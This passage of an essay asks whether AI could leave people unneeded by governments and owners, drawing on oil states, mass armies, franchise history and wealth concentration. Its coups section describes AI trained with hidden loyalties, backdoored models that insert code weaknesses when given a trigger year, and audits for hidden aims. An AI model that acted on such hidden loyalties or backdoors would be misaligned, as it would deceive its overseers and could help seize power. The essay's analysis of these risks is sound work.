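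The other reason is that most of the years since 1800 provide little evidence about the effects of oil. In 1949 only four countries produced as much as $100 worth of oil per person a year, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts. One study that Andersen and Ross cite put governments' share at 50 per cent in the early 1960s and 98 per cent by 1974. Oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers.

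This is a convincing explanation of why the two sets of results differ, though Andersen and Ross say they can't prove that nationalisation caused the change. They also estimate that oil accounts for only about 4.5 per cent of the variation in democracy scores within authoritarian oil states since the mid-1980s. Smith and Waldner think any curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Mexico and Indonesia became democratic despite their oil, and Latin American producers generally did too.

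The evidence therefore supports only the claim that an independent income helps some autocrats resist demands for democracy. It doesn't show that such an income leads governments to take away rights people already have, as the forecasts about rich democracies assume. The timing also suggests that it matters who receives the money. Most AI profits now go to companies, as most oil profits once did. A government that took over those profits to pay its citizens an income would be more like a rentier state than one that left the profits with the companies.

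### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Some theories of oil states predict that rulers will buy off the population with free services, while others predict that they will keep the money. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, point out that both happen. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource incomes, slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s.

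| Deaths per 1,000 births | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average | 32 | 89 |

Eibl and Hertog label the Omani figures child mortality and the others infant mortality, so it is safer to compare each country with its own region than with the other country. Even so, the difference is very large, and neither government depended on its people's work for most of its income.

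Oman's early oil years show that money alone wasn't enough to make a government look after its people. Sultan Said, who ruled when production began in the 1960s, spent 75 per cent of his 1968 budget on defence, 1.3 per cent on health and 0.8 per cent on education. He thought schools bred rebellion and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

A left-wing revolt had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965, and by 1970 rebels were also organising in the rest of the country. That July the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. Qaboos and the British believed that development would prevent a revolution. The number of schoolchildren rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Qaboos also kept building up the army. He could afford both because oil income was growing fast.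 In 1975 he spent 45 per cent of the budget on defence and security, but the remainder was more than three times the entire 1973 budget.

Eibl and Hertog then tested the explanation worldwide. They took countries where a mass movement seriously threatened to replace the government, and compared them with a weighted combination of countries that faced no such threat. In oil-rich countries, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the 15 years after the threat appeared, and access to health care became more equal. They found no consistent improvement in oil-poor countries, whose rulers may have been just as frightened but had less to spend. Separatist movements didn't consistently lead to improvements either, probably because people who want their own state aren't satisfied with better hospitals.

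The test relies on 14 threatened oil-rich countries for health and only nine for secondary schooling, and the result holds for left-wing movements but not for religious or far-right ones. Neglect can also cause revolts, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. But together with the records from Oman, the test is good evidence that a government may invest in people it doesn't need if it fears them.

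The Gulf states also show that being needed does not guarantee being looked after. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population and do almost all of its private-sector work. They have no vote, can rarely become citizens and risk deportation if they cause trouble. Qatari citizens, whose work the economy could mostly do without, receive public jobs, free health care and other benefits.

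### What Norway had before oil

When Norway found its first large oilfield in 1969, men had been able to vote since 1898 and women since 1913, and a national insurance scheme with old-age and disability pensions had started in 1967. VoxEU's *Norway's wealth* identifies Norway's long experience of democracy as the main difference between it and oil exporters such as Iran and Nigeria, since elected politicians are less likely than dictators to seize oil money to stay in power.

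Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, tested a similar idea about economic growth. Where courts and officials are weak, an ambitious person can gain more by grabbing resource money than by building a business. They found that resources lowered national income in countries with such institutions and raised it in countries that rewarded production. In a later blog post, *Impact of oil richness for the Norwegian economy*, they add that Norway's offshore drilling was technically difficult, which also encouraged productive work.

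Their study measured income, not welfare or rights, but Norway does show that a democracy can share a huge windfall widely. A history of democracy does not guarantee this outcome. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades, partly thanks to oil money, before its elected leaders dismantled the democratic system.

Norway is also an incomplete test of what AI might do. Most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, and the country has conscripted women as well as men since 2015. Its government gained a second source of income while still collecting those taxes, so Norway's experience doesn't show whether the government could do without its people.

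### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

Harari's argument about need seems most plausible in wartime. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied taxes in 20 countries over two centuries and found that giving more people the vote did little by itself to raise taxes on the rich. The big increases came when countries fought wars with mass armies, which Scheve and Stasavage defined as at least 2 per cent of the population in uniform. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Countries that stayed out of the First World War raised their top rates much less.

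The cost of fighting doesn't fully explain this, since Britain's first income tax, introduced in 1799 to pay for its war with France, took the same 10 per cent from everyone with more than £200 a year. Scheve and Stasavage think mass conscription convinced people that if the state forced young men to risk their lives while factory owners profited from war contracts, it was fair for the owners to give up some of their wealth.

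On this account, soldiers gained from both their usefulness and a persuasive moral argument, which also influenced voting rights. In 1918 Britain extended the vote to almost all men over 21, and to men as young as 19 if they had served in the war, but it barred conscientious objectors for five years. The argument helped only people whose claims others were willing to hear. Black Americans served in both world wars, yet southern states kept most of them from voting until 1965.

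Mass armies later became less common. Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that railways had made it possible to supply huge armies, but that precise long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Taxes on the rich then fell, as Scheve and Stasavage's theory predicts. The top American rate went from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988.

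But governments kept looking after ordinary people when they no longer needed them as soldiers. Public social spending in OECD countries rose from about 15 per cent of GDP in 1980 to about 21 per cent in the early 2020s. Ageing populations explain part of the increase, and these governments still needed workers and votes. Still, the record is evidence against any simple version of Harari's claim in which welfare depends on military service.

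### Whether drones have replaced soldiers

Harari thought the best armies had already stopped needing masses of people. The war in Ukraine is a hard test of this claim, because both sides use drones on a vast scale. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

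Ukraine has nevertheless been badly short of soldiers. It lowered the minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 in April 2024. In February 2025 it began offering volunteers aged 18 to 24 a million hryvnias, about $24,000, for a year's service. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament in January 2026 that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and about 2 million people were wanted for avoiding the draft.

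Drones have changed what soldiers do more than they have removed the need for them. Most drones need a pilot and people to repair and supply them, and infantry still have to hold ground. An early sign that this could change came in July 2025, when a Ukrainian brigade said it had taken a position and captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. People still controlled the machines remotely, so the operation kept soldiers out of danger but did not show that an army could manage with very few of them. Armies might need far fewer people if software could fly and coordinate most of their drones.

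The war also shows that needing soldiers doesn't always lead a government to grant rights. Russia more than doubled its national signing bonus to 400,000 roubles in 2024, and many regions added far more. It has used money to attract recruits while continuing to suppress opposition.

### Votes as a way to prevent revolution

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), offer the best-known model in which fear produces democracy. It works like this:

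1. A rich elite governs, and the poor majority would gain from taking its wealth.
2. The poor can organise a revolution only occasionally, for instance during a recession.
3. When they can, the elite offers them money. But the poor know that the elite can stop paying once the danger has passed.
4. If the promise isn't believable, the elite gives the poor the vote, which lets them keep taxing the rich in calmer years.
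5. The elite accepts this because a revolution would cost it even more.

Suppose the elite can pay the poor at most 10 a year and, unless the poor have the vote, pay only in years when revolution is possible. A revolution would be worth 60 to the poor over ten years, after subtracting the damage it causes. If revolution is possible in only one of those years, the poor would get just 10 in payments, so they revolt unless they get the vote, which could bring them 100. If revolution is possible in nine of the ten years, they would get 90 and may accept payments without the vote.

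In this model, a brief danger leads to voting rights, while a permanent one can lead to welfare without democracy. That might help explain why imperial Germany, which had a strong and lasting workers' movement, introduced sickness insurance and pensions in the 1880s but didn't let parliament choose the government.

Some direct evidence supports the role of fear. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the machine-breaking Swing Riots gave more support to pro-reform politicians in the 1831 election, which led to the Reform Act of 1832. The rioters themselves gained little, because the Act mainly gave votes to men with property.

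The model doesn't explain every case. Women won the vote in many countries without any prospect of an armed revolt. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over the distribution of wealth in only a little over half of them.

For AI, the important question is whether people keep the vote once they can no longer threaten revolt. In the model, people who could never revolt would never have received the vote. But people in today's democracies already have it, and taking it away brings its own risks and losses. In Acemoglu and Robinson's later work, a democracy lasts if the elite would lose more by overthrowing it than by paying its taxes. If repression were cheap, the elite would lose less by an overthrow. A very large income from AI could make an overthrow more tempting, but it could also make generous payments to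 the public easier to afford.

### Schools that taught obedience

Harari says that states built schools because they needed literate soldiers and workers. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan gives a less flattering explanation. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), she analysed data on 109 countries over 200 years and found that becoming a democracy had little or no effect on primary school enrolment on average. Governments typically began running primary schools almost a century before their countries became democratic. In three-quarters of the countries that became democratic, most children already had access to primary schooling by the time they did.

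Enrolment did grow after democratisation where most children had previously lacked a school. Voters can therefore get a government to build schools, but autocrats had usually built them already. A second study by Paglayan, published in 2022, suggests that they did so because they hoped schools would teach children to respect authority. She found that governments tended to expand primary education after civil wars, when rulers had become afraid of the population. After Chile's civil war of 1859, enrolment grew most in the provinces that had rebelled.

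Sultan Said believed the opposite, that education leads to revolt, and both theories could be right, depending on what schools teach. Paglayan's findings are strong evidence that providing a public service does not prove a government values its people, or even needs their skills. They also make the future of schooling harder to predict. A government that no longer needed workers might keep its schools as a means of control, or it might replace them with surveillance and AI persuasion if those were cheaper.

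### People who don't work

Pensioners, many disabled people and all young children have rights and public support without doing work an employer would pay for. If governments cared only about usefulness, they would presumably spend much less on these groups. In the United States, the official poverty rate for people aged 65 and over fell from 35 per cent in 1959 to about 10 per cent in 2023, largely because of Social Security.

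Defenders of the pessimistic view can reply that people who work protect those who don't. Parents vote for schools, and workers support pensions because they expect to grow old. Children are also future workers, and pensioners are past ones. If nobody worked, schools and pensions might lose this support.

This reply is persuasive about where the support came from, but less so about what keeps it going. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Campbell shows that Social Security made older Americans unusually active voters by giving them the means and a reason to take part in politics. They then helped defeat attempts to cut the program. Eibl and Hertog expect something similar in oil states, where withdrawing a benefit could give the opposition a cause to unite around. Depending on the state can therefore give people political power, provided their votes count or their protests threaten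 the government.

Disabled Americans also won rights without much economic leverage. In 1977 protesters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks, until the government signed rules against discrimination in programmes it funded. They had outside help, including food from the Black Panthers and support from trade unions, but they weren't threatening to withhold their work.

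Nazi Germany, one of Harari's own examples of a state that needed its masses, shows how badly a government can treat people whom officials judge useless when they have no such protection. In 1940 and 1941 its "T4" programme murdered about 70,000 disabled people in gas chambers, and its propaganda portrayed them as a burden on the nation. The government officially halted the programme after relatives and church leaders protested, then continued the killing less openly.

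### If machines do both the work and the repression

Governments have had separate reasons to need people and to fear them, and the cases differ in which was present:

| | People can seriously threaten the government | People cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **The government needs their work or service** | Britain in 1918 | Migrant workers in Qatar |
| **The government can largely do without it** | Oman around 1970 | Equatorial Guinea |

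If AI took over production but not repression, many countries would become more like Oman. Their governments would have plenty of money and a population that could still cause trouble, so paying people would be a sensible way to stay in power. If AI took over repression first, workers could become more like Qatar's migrants, who are needed but can't demand much.

Equatorial Guinea is the most worrying comparison because AI might supply both a government's wealth and its guards. Oil produces the country's wealth, and its president, Teodoro Obiang, relied for years on guards from Morocco, who were less likely than local soldiers to side with his opponents. Most governments can't hire enough foreigners to control a large population, so they depend on local soldiers and police, who may refuse to shoot. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government,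 and the security forces that had gathered to stop them held back. Eibl and Hertog treat such defections as one of the main risks of repression. A force of autonomous machines would remove much of that risk for whoever controlled it, though people would still have to build and maintain the machines unless AI did that as well.

Norway and the pensioners don't fit the table well, because elections and courts protect people in both cases whether or not the government currently needs or fears them. They are the best evidence that people can keep their standing after the government stops needing them. But in both cases the officials and soldiers who obeyed the law were still human, and most voters still worked. Equatorial Guinea was not an established democracy before it had oil. No long-standing democracy has had a government that needed few people for either money or force, so the cases of Norway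 and Equatorial Guinea can't settle what would happen in one.

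## Whether wealth and power gather in a small elite

If governments and companies came to need few people, whoever owned or controlled the machines could become very powerful. Harari's third threat is the rise of such an elite. People could join it by owning capital, having skills that stay scarce, commanding AI systems that carry out their orders, or paying for biological upgrades. The evidence is best for ownership, because wealth is already concentrated and statisticians measure it every quarter.

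### When income follows ownership

Wealth is much more unequal than income. This matters less while most people live on wages, but if labour's share of income falls, income becomes distributed more like wealth, even if no assets change hands. Suppose two households, the Lees and the Grants, earn equal wages, but the Lees own 5 per cent of their combined assets and the Grants own 95 per cent. If both earn the same rate of return, the Grants' share of the households' total income rises towards 95 per cent as wages make up less of it.

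| Labour share | The Lees' wages and asset income | The Grants' wages and asset income | The Grants' income as a multiple of the Lees' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $60,000 + $4,000 | $60,000 + $76,000 | 2.1 |
| 30% | $30,000 + $7,000 | $30,000 + $133,000 | 4.4 |
| 5% | $5,000 + $9,500 | $5,000 + $180,500 | 12.8 |

With a labour share of 5 per cent, the two households' combined income would have to be about 4.4 times as large for the Lees to get back to $64,000. Rapid growth could achieve that, but the Lees would still receive only 7 per cent of the total, down from 32 per cent.

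America's labour share has fallen by far less than this. But Krugman thinks the fall is already contributing to oligarchy, because the income shifted away from workers goes mostly to a small class of very rich owners.

### Who owns the shares

The richest 1 per cent of American households held 32.5 per cent of household wealth, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, according to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). The poorer half held 2.3 per cent.

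Shares are even more concentrated. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* gives these figures for early 2026, with the top row worked out from the other two:

| Households, ranked by wealth | Part of all household-owned shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 10% | About 87% |
| Next 40% | 11.6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1.1% |

The middle group held 17.2 per cent in 1989. These figures include both private and listed corporations but exclude shares held in workplace pensions, so they somewhat overstate the concentration.

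The recent increase comes mainly from the stock market. The Straits Times' *Rich Americans had a good 2025* reports that the richest 0.1 per cent added 40 per cent to their wealth in three years, twice the gain of the bottom 90 per cent, whose money is mostly in their homes. Enthusiasm for AI has pushed share prices up, and Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) warns that households could lose a lot if the rally reverses. The figures therefore show who would gain if AI companies proved as profitable as investors expect, but AI may not yet have moved this much income from workers to owners.

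Wealth concentration has also fallen before. The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* cites Piketty's estimate that the top 1 per cent held nearly half of American wealth in 1928 and 1929, before their share declined for decades. Piketty told the newspaper that the current rise is "all due to policies" and that politics can change quickly. But the earlier decline came when governments needed mass armies and industrial workers, and that need may have made it easier to pass high taxes on the rich.

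### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent.

The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that build the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the two together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the share is probably less than half. The rest runs other companies' models, and systems such as those that choose what people see on Instagram.

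This division could disappear within a few years. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 per cent of the world's compute and their compute grew a third faster each year than the world's, they would have about 80 per cent after five years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that such growth could continue without dramatic economic change.

Five companies own most of the chips, but millions of savers hold shares in those companies. Control can still be more concentrated than ownership. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta but a much smaller part of its stock, so he can decide how the company uses its data centres even if most other shareholders disagree.

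### Capital after full automation

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) ask what would happen to fortunes once machines could do all work. Piketty claimed that inequality keeps growing unless something interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when extra machines were worth little without extra workers, so capital earned less as the rich accumulated it. If machines no longer need workers, this limit on inequality disappears.

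Small differences in saving and returns would then compound. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 10 per cent a year and reinvests four-fifths of that, while another has $1 million, earns 8 per cent and reinvests half. The first fortune grows by 8 per cent a year and the second by 4 per cent. After 50 years the first is 66 times as large as the second, up from ten times at the start.

Trammell and Patel expect the gap in returns to persist because the fastest-growing companies are often private, and small investors mostly can't buy their shares. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. The poorer half of Americans also hold about half their wealth in property, and ordinary houses don't help produce chips or robots. New entrepreneurs now displace some old fortunes, but that would end if AI founded the companies and the existing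 rich owned the AI.

The same reasoning applies to countries. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines and methods that make their plentiful labour more productive. If labour no longer mattered, a country's income would depend mostly on how much capital it already had.

Trammell and Patel conclude that only high, progressive taxes on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme. They think a future democracy could accept such taxes more easily than today's democracies can, because it would no longer need to reward hard work. But owners can move new investment abroad. If two countries started with equal capital and all new investment went to the one with lower taxes, that country would have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade at a return of 5 per cent a year. At 100 per cent, it would take one year. Trammell and Patel therefore want governments to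 coordinate the tax worldwide, which they admit will be very hard.

### Whether capital would keep accumulating

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht thinks this argument jumps to an extreme case. He points out that labour's share of income reaches zero only if machines can replace people perfectly in everything, or if capital grows without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if its return stays above what savers demand, however much capital there is. A shortage of land or energy could prevent this.

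Obsolescence could prevent it too. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose about 30 per cent of their value each year. An owner who wants a 5 per cent return therefore needs a chip to earn about 35 per cent of its price each year. If chips became so plentiful that they earned less, owners would stop adding to the stock. Capital's share of income might then settle at 60 or 70 per cent. Albrecht adds that, as long as workers still matter, a tax on capital also lowers their wages, because it leaves them with fewer machines to work with.

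This is a good reason not to tax capital today as if full automation had already arrived, but it is a weaker reason to think that wealth won't gather in a small elite. If capital's share settled at 70 per cent, the Grants would still have more than four times the Lees' income.

A commenter on the essay, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes the opposite objection, that today's rich may not keep their position either. Fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, and AI systems would be better than people at choosing which to buy. Capital could end up belonging to AI systems. That would require the law to let software own property, or human owners to keep legal title while losing real control, so this outcome is more speculative than rich families staying rich.

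### People whose skills stay scarce

An elite could also consist of people whose work AI makes more valuable. Experiments have had mixed results on whether AI helps the best workers most. The assistant for customer-support agents mainly helped beginners. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 453 professionals did short writing tasks. ChatGPT cut the time they took by 40 per cent and raised quality by 18 per cent. It also narrowed the gap between weak and strong writers.

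Nicholas Otis and colleagues found the reverse when they gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. The adviser had no clear effect on average, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well did about 15 per cent better, and those who had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. The weaker entrepreneurs tended to ask about harder problems. A chatbot can write a decent letter for a poor writer, but a struggling shopkeeper has to choose the right question and then judge the advice. AI may therefore narrow gaps in well-defined tasks and widen them in work that depends on judgement.

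The gap is widest among AI researchers. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old about $250 million over four years. Such offers can make commercial sense because one person's idea can affect a very large budget. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A researcher who made that compute 1 per cent more productive would be worth $500 million to the company. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained the pay of star performers in a similar way, arguing that a small advantage in talent is worth a great deal when one person's work can reach a huge market.

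Very few people earn this much, and their advantage might not last. Their employers are trying to automate AI research, and Drago and Laine expect that if this succeeds, anyone with enough compute could copy a star researcher's skills. But by then the researchers may already be rich. AI companies pay them largely in shares, which would keep or gain value even after their skills no longer earned them high pay.

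### Taking power with fewer helpers

A rich person can't rule a country with money alone, because soldiers and police may hold back from using force, as they did in Leipzig in 1989. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, members of parliament got past the troops and voted it down within hours. The country's Constitutional Court later credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and soldiers who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

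In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They describe three dangers and propose safeguards for each:

| Danger | How it could arise | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with systems that obey him personally | Official systems that follow the law and refuse to help with a coup |
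| Hidden loyalties | Someone at an AI company secretly trains its models to serve him, and the government and army then adopt them | Outside inspection of models and how companies train them, and strong internal security |
| Exclusive access | A few people have far more capable AI than anyone else and use it for strategy, persuasion or cyberattacks | Disclosure of what the systems can do, and access for several institutions that can check one another |

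Some experiments bear on hidden loyalties. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. In a later test, Anthropic asked four teams to find a hidden aim that it had trained into a model. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only talk to the model, not examine its workings or training data. Inspection can work, but inspectors may need much more access than ordinary customers have. The hidden aim was fairly harmless, and nobody had designed it to survive a determined search.

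Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and the argument assumes AI that can replace most of an army or civil service. Ukraine's shortage of soldiers shows that AI is still far from replacing most of an army. An elected leader could do a lot of damage with less capable AI, for example by using it to monitor opponents and replace the officials most likely to object.

The safeguards also conflict with other aims. A company might limit a dangerous cyber tool to a few trusted people so that criminals can't use it, but this gives them the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues worry about. Giving courts, parliament and several agencies supervised access would reduce both risks, though each extra user makes a leak more likely. If military AI must follow the law, someone must also decide what the law is during a disputed election, when a leader may have judges on his side.

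### Whether the rich could upgrade themselves

Harari's superhuman elite would need biological advantages that other people couldn't afford. The nearest existing technology is embryo selection. A couple having IVF can test several embryos, add up thousands of small genetic differences into a score for a trait, and implant the embryo with the best score. The expected gain is roughly:

*gain = lead of the best embryo's score × accuracy of the score × spread of the trait among siblings*

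The highest-scoring of five embryos typically scores 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and the highest-scoring of 20 scores 1.87 above it. If the score has a correlation of 0.2 with IQ among siblings, and siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of 11 points, choosing from five embryos gains about 2.6 IQ points and choosing from 20 gains about 4.1. The extra 15 embryos therefore add only about 1.5 points, and few couples produce 20 usable embryos.

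In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting embryos by genetic score would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average, with a wide range of possible results. In large families with grown children, they found that the child with the highest genetic score for height usually wasn't the tallest. Companies now claim larger gains from better scores, but nobody can check these claims in adults yet because the oldest children selected this way are still very young. In 2024, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics concluded that this kind of selection wasn't ready for clinical use.

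In 2025 two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, charged between about $6,000 and $50,000 for such tests, on top of the cost of IVF, which affluent couples can afford and most others can't. But fewer than 3 per cent of American babies are born through IVF, and only some of their parents select for such traits. Demand could grow, because in a survey published in 2023 by Michelle Meyer and colleagues, 38 per cent of Americans said that if they were already having IVF, they would probably use embryo selection to improve a child's chance of attending a top-100 college.

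Brain implants are even further from creating an elite. Most people who have them are paralysed volunteers in medical trials. In a 2023 study, a woman who could no longer speak clearly used an implant to produce 62 words a minute, compared with around 160 in ordinary conversation. About one word in four was wrong when she could use a large vocabulary. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had about 20 participants by early 2026. Many of the fine threads in its first patient's brain slipped out of place within weeks, though the company restored much of the lost performance by changing the software.

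These benefits are large for a paralysed person, but a healthy person would need brain surgery and would type less well with the implant than by hand. Future devices may do more, and the effects of embryo selection could add up over several generations. But a child selected as an embryo today won't start work for about 20 years, while a rich person can buy more AI immediately. If an elite forms soon, its advantage will probably come from what it owns and controls.

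### What could spread the gains

Competition already limits how much AI companies can keep for themselves. Many developers publish open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best of these about four months behind the leading closed models. A company that charged far too much for routine work would therefore lose customers to a free model that was nearly as good. The price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen very quickly.

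Neither trend gives everyone equal access. Running an open model still takes chips, and the five largest owners have most of them. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic competed for compute. Matching last year's performance can get cheaper while the best performance stays expensive. A lag of four months also matters more if progress speeds up. The lag makes little difference to a firm that uses AI to sort invoices, but it could be decisive in a cyberattack or a race to automate research.

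AI companies have competed intensely. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and xAI agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic, a competitor. Trammell and Patel note that the inventors of a new technology have usually captured only a small part of its benefits. Most of the gains from railways, for example, went to people who bought and sold the goods carried by rail. But if the customers who benefit are mostly large companies, competition between AI developers moves money from one group of shareholders to another, and 87 per cent of household-owned shares belong to the same tenth of households.

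Governments can act more directly, by breaking up monopolies or taxing large fortunes. The economist Emmanuel Saez, quoted in The Straits Times, says American democracy used both methods to end the extreme inequality of the late nineteenth century. In California, campaigners gathered signatures in 2026 for a one-time 5 per cent tax on billionaires. The Spokesman-Review counted at least 12 billionaires who left the state that year, and 23 who moved in or became billionaires there. The tax was only a proposal at the time of the count, so these numbers are weak evidence of what a permanent tax would do.

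### Whether access to AI gives people power

Cheap AI could give almost everyone tutoring, legal help and medical advice, which would greatly improve living standards. Whether it would also give people power depends on what they use AI for.

Some gains from AI don't depend on having better AI than anyone else. A tenant who learns from an AI assistant that her eviction notice is invalid can stay in her flat even if her landlord has a more expensive assistant. But in a contest, the outcome depends on how much each side has relative to the other. If a tenant and a property company both use AI to bid for the same flat, the one with more money still gets it. Political campaigns that use AI to persuade voters are also contests of this kind. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot spends $240 a year, while OpenAI plans to spend as much on compute in 2026 as about 208 million such customers would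 pay in a year.

Access to a chatbot doesn't give people control over it, because the company can change it, raise its price or close their accounts. Nobody can easily take back an open model once someone has downloaded it, so open models give their users, including criminals, more independence.

Even good advice doesn't give people leverage over an institution that can ignore them. AI would have made it easier for people caught up in Robodebt to write their appeals, but winning an appeal didn't stop the scheme. It might have become too expensive to run, but only if a very large number of people had appealed.
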